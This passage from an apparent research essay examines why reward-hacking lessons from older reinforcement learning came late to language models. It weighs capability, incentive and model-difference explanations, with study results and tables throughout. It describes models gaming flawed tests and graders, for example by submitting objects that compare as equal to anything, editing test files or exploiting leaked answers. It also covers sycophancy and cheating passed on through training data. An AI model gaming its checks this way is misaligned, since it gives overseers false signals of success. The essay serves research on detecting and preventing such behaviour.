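A language model paper may cite none of the older work because its team had never heard of it, knew the lesson but ignored it, or had no use for it yet. If community boundaries caused a delay, teams with contacts in the older field should have handled the failure sooner, and other teams should have changed their practice soon after they heard of the lesson. The pattern should be different if the delay arose because earlier models were too weak to find the exploits, because developers had reasons not to act on what they knew, or because language models behave so differently that researchers had to demonstrate the lesson again.

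### Models too weak to exploit the reward

If the capability explanation is right, there was often no delay, because weak models don't find the exploits. Even a developer who had read the whole literature would have seen no failure to prevent. Exploits should then appear as models grow stronger, at about the same time in every company, regardless of what its staff have read.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with type 1 diabetes. They trained networks of different sizes on each flawed reward and measured the true reward separately. The largest networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

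| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Did the true reward fall? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Health costs count too little | No | No |
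| COVID-19 | Political costs left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Diabetes | Medical risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In the task where average speed replaces journey time, the policy controls a car that is about to join a motorway. Suppose nine other cars are already on it. If the car merges, all ten slow to 85 km/h. If it stops on the slip road, the other nine continue at 100 km/h and the average across all ten is 90 km/h, although the tenth car never arrives. Small networks learned to merge, but networks above a certain size stopped the car instead.

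Four of the five harmful rewards produced a sudden shift of this kind. A developer who knew the older literature could have tested a flawed reward on a small model, seen no problem and reasonably concluded that the warning did not apply. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between proxy and true reward only in the average-speed task, so checking the correlation beforehand would have missed most of the harm. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a trusted one, but each detector performed close to chance on at least one task.

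Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar threshold in language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models on programming problems using a test program with three loopholes. One let a model submit an object that compares as equal to anything. A solution counted as an exploit if it scored at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and less than 10 percent on the complete ones. At the end of training, the exploit rate was 8 percent for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent for the 7 billion model and 65 percent for the 14 billion model.

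Some exploits need much less ability. In the 2026 text gridworlds, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stepped back and forth for points, and in 2019 a version of GPT-2 about half that size learned to copy its sources. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models were "not powerful enough" for adversarial strategies, by which they meant active manipulation of the reward model, but the models did show ordinary over-optimisation. The gap between the proxy score and the gold score was almost the same for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The experiment compared only these two sizes, so it could easily have missed a threshold.

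Among finished models, the stronger ones often exploit less. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test show smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that exploitation fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models. A likely reason is that stronger models can more often do the task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Developers may also have trained newer models not to cheat. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about model size from such comparisons because the models also differ in training, prompts and tasks.

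Thaman also compared two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter pretrained network. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly from example answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent and R1-Zero 13.9 percent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap, but size cannot account for any of it. The capability explanation therefore works better if some exploits appeared late because they required a particular training method, not a larger model.

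### Developers who knew and did not act

A company has little use for knowledge of an old failure if acting on it would delay a release, cost too much or lower a benchmark score. If incentives explain the delays, the evidence should show that developers knew about failures before they became public. It should also show that developers fixed exploits quickly when the exploits spoiled their own training, but slowly when the exploits made a product or a score look better.

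OpenAI made the clearest admission after the GPT-4o episode, when it wrote that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time before the update. Answer length is a less prominent example. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues describe very long answers, even where a short one would be better, as "a real issue that we have observed" in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup. People at OpenAI therefore knew of the problem in 2022, a year before Singhal and colleagues published the first thorough study of it. They did mention it in print, and it is unclear from the footnote whether the company had a good remedy and chose not to use it.

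In early 2026 Barber and Denain published interviews with 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build training environments for them. The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important sign of quality, so by then they hardly needed a warning from another field, and their difficulties were practical. One founder said that it takes "many many iterations" to check a task for exploits. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and companies struggled to supervise enough contractors to keep quality up as the number of tasks grew. A researcher complained that the usual practice was to have AI write a copy of a website, and that the copy was full of bugs and useless for training.

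The interviews also suggest a strong incentive to fix exploits. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a faulty task bought for $200 can waste twelve times its price in computing. Some interviewees sell environments and had a commercial reason to stress quality, but the calculation does not depend on their opinions.

Cost has a more direct effect on the choice of grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared language models as judges of medical and scientific answers. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel on 76 to 82 percent of verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92 percent. The better judge is much more expensive to run, which is partly why weak judges remain common. When GPT-4o-mini provided the reward, the scores it gave rose sharply during training, while the panel's scores rose much less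 and then levelled off.

Other remedies take little effort. Thaman cut the rate of exploits by 88 percent, or 5.7 percentage points, with simple changes to the environment, such as removing grading files that the agent had no need to see. The agents solved as many tasks as before. The burden of such fixes is therefore a poor explanation for their absence, and ignorance or inattention becomes more likely.

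### Language models as a different kind of learner

Unlike most game-playing agents, a language model begins reinforcement learning with habits learned from text, including text about software tests and how people cheat on them. Developers who had seen simulated boats and creatures exploit their rewards might suspect that a language model would too, but they couldn't predict what it would do. On this view, the apparent delay was the time researchers needed to repeat the experiments on language models. If so, models of similar ability trained on the same flawed reward should behave differently depending on what they learned earlier.

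Some of the best evidence comes from a failed attempt to produce reward hacking. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems that the group built with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker tests whether a solution really works. The problem descriptions include enough hints to work out the flaw.

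EleutherAI used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and in some runs let the models try again after feedback. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine attempts to write a working program, with bugs that the flawed checker missed.

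EleutherAI then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on the other 13 types. The table gives approximate exploit rates.

| Model | Told to look for exploits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35% | Under 5% |

The two models were about equally good at finding new exploits on request, but GPT-OSS used them far more often without being asked, so capability alone can't explain the difference. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3's lower tendency to use exploits unprompted also made it slow to learn them through reinforcement learning, but had not yet run the matching experiment on GPT-OSS.

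Model families do not always differ, however. Beigi and colleagues found exploit rates of 45 to 50 percent in Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These results do not contradict EleutherAI's, because the loopholes and training methods were different. But a developer could not have predicted either set of results from the model's name.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's earlier training can matter. In the study, models solve arithmetic puzzles by completing one Python file, and can cheat by changing the puzzle or the file that tests the answer. Only two of eight openly available models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, while the other six got better at the puzzles.

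The researchers then fine-tuned the resistant models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2 percent of the solutions, fewer than 200, were cheats. The usual filter had kept them because it accepts any solution that passes the tests. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96 percent of puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B still almost never did. An exploit can therefore pass from one model to another through training data. Early researchers working on games and simulated evolution had no reason to consider this route.

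*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary work at Anthropic that used documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit rewards. The documents gave no demonstrations, but training on them could still make the behaviour either more or less common.

A later experiment suggests that Qwen 3's resistance depends partly on the training problems. In August 2026 EleutherAI built *qwen3-8b-djinnsdf-dolci*, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 73,000 documents about reward hacking and then on ordinary conversations. When a prompt asked it to cheat, it succeeded in 2.1 percent of attempts, compared with 0.9 percent for the standard model. Reinforcement learning on problems where the three types of exploit the model already used were common led to almost total exploitation within tens of steps. This did not happen when those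 types were rare.

The first exploits can also look much like those in simulated evolution. In a separate study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and searched its written reasoning for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such word for 62.5 percent of 56 exploits at an early stage, compared with 16.7 percent of 192 exploits later. The early exploits seem to have been accidental. The same sequence may not occur in reinforcement learning, because the model was imitating examples and not learning from a reward.

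These findings are a good reason to repeat old experiments on language models before predicting how often the models will cheat, but a much weaker reason to leave a known loophole open. EleutherAI's secure checker, for example, rejects a false solution whether it comes from Qwen, GPT-OSS or a random search.

### Which explanation fits each case

No single explanation fits all five cases. Test suites need two rows because their histories in training and in benchmarks differ.

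| Case | Best explanation | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | Incentive, mainly cost | Records of what continuous labelling would have cost and gained in 2020 |
| Text metrics and answer length | Incentive | Whether answers became shorter when benchmarks stopped favouring length |
| Test suites in training | Capability, including new training methods | Reinforcement learning on flawed tests with models from 2021 |
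| Test suites in benchmarks | Community boundaries | Whether AI teams begin to check patches by hand after learning of the problem |
| Training environments | Little delay in Gaia2; cost or inattention elsewhere | Dated records of when developers noticed each flaw |
| User approval | Incentive | Whether companies that do not use ratings in training test for sycophancy sooner |

Divisions between communities are a poor explanation for the delay with reward models, because the Atari and GPT-2 projects shared authors. Limited capability is also a poor explanation, since GPT-2 was strong enough to learn the wrong behaviour. OpenAI gave up continuous labelling for practical reasons, which fits the incentive explanation. The decision may have been sensible, since an incentive to accept a known risk does not imply carelessness.

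The case of answer length is harder to decide. Community boundaries fit the 2023 study's missing citations, but not its authors' links to summarisation research. The difference explanation accounts for the lack of a ready remedy, and incentives account for the rest of the delay, because both human raters and benchmarks favoured longer answers. Comparing answer lengths before and after AlpacaEval corrected its scores in 2024 might help, but the 2023 study came out so shortly before the correction that their effects would be hard to separate.

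Limited model capability could help explain the delay for test suites used in training, because the failure required both competent coding models and widespread reinforcement learning on tests. If a coding model from 2021 learned to exploit flawed tests as readily as a recent one, training methods alone would have to explain the delay.

Benchmarks are different because SWE-bench's weak tests misjudged patches as soon as people used them, even without a model looking for an exploit. The boundary explanation predicts the contrast in manual checking that Martinez and Franch found between software engineering teams and AI papers. But an AI company could also have preferred the higher score it gets without manual checking. If the company's researchers learn of the 2015 studies and still report only the number of patches that pass, incentive becomes the better explanation.

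In training environments, the speed of the response depended on who suffered from the flaw. Froger and colleagues fixed the Gaia2 verifier in their next experiments because the exploit was ruining their own training. SWE-bench's leaked answers could only raise scores, and they lasted from 2023 to 2025. This contrast fits the incentive explanation, although a leak that raises scores is also harder to notice. By early 2026, one researcher Barber and Denain interviewed treated protection against this leak as a minimum requirement. Barber and Denain also remark in a note that different people often work on RLHF and on coding environments. This may be a boundary inside the AI industry, but a single remark is too little evidence to tell whether it delayed anything.

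For user approval, OpenAI's admission makes incentives the easiest explanation to support. Unfamiliarity with recommender research may still have made the favourable user trial more persuasive, so both could have contributed to the delay.

General machine learning researchers also had less need to read work from the older fields than the separate venues suggest. In the introduction to a January 2022 paper, Pan and colleagues cited reward hacking in games, text summarisation and autonomous driving, as well as the harm from recommenders that maximise viewing time. A developer who read the paper when it appeared, ten months before ChatGPT's release, would have seen most of the warning without reading a journal on robotics or recommender systems.

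### Hindsight and the choice of cases

Each of the five cases pairs an old failure with a similar one in language models. Choosing cases this way makes the older work look more prophetic than it was, because it leaves out the warnings that came to nothing. Judging developers fairly requires considering how all the warnings looked before anyone knew which would matter.

The nine rewards that Pan and colleagues tested give a rough idea of how often a flaw causes harm. Larger networks caused no harm with four of them. In Riverraid, for example, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Better agents shot less but survived longer and collected points at checkpoints, so both rewards rose.

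Even this count is uncertain. The summary table lists both Riverraid rewards as harmless, but some agents trained on one exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start, and longer training on the other eventually lowered the true reward. In the diabetes task, by contrast, larger networks reduced medical risk and used more insulin, which counts as harm only because the researchers used the patient's expected cost as the true reward. The nine rewards are also too few and too carefully chosen to show how often flawed rewards cause harm in general.

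Some feared problems in language research also proved milder than expected. Google's translation team worried in 2016 that training on BLEU would reward the wrong thing, but its raters found no clear harm. EleutherAI tried to produce reward exploitation in Qwen 3 and mostly failed. Six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues first tested did not exploit an open loophole. If those results had come out before any coding model was known to cheat, developers might have cited them as evidence that earlier examples of reward exploitation did not apply to language models.

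Acting on every warning would also have taken a lot of time. Suppose a team in 2020 had a list of 60 old exploits and needed a week to test its system for each. If six of them would eventually have caused trouble, the team would spend ten weeks testing for every failure it prevented. That is well worth doing for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it is a heavy burden for a small research project.

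The choice of cases can also make the boundaries look worse than they were. When people learn a lesson in time, the failure may never happen, and nobody writes a paper about it. The origins of the KL penalty and held-out tests are known because researchers described them, but there would be no public record of an engineer who read about CoastRunners and closed a loophole without publishing the fix. Companies also keep many failures private, including some that their staff may have recognised immediately from older work.

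A better test would start from the warnings instead of the failures. Researchers could take the 30 examples in the original April 2018 version of Krakovna's public list and look for a counterpart to each in language models. They could then ask developers whether they had known of each example and what they did about it. If most of the 30 never recurred, ignoring the list in 2018 was more reasonable than it seems now.
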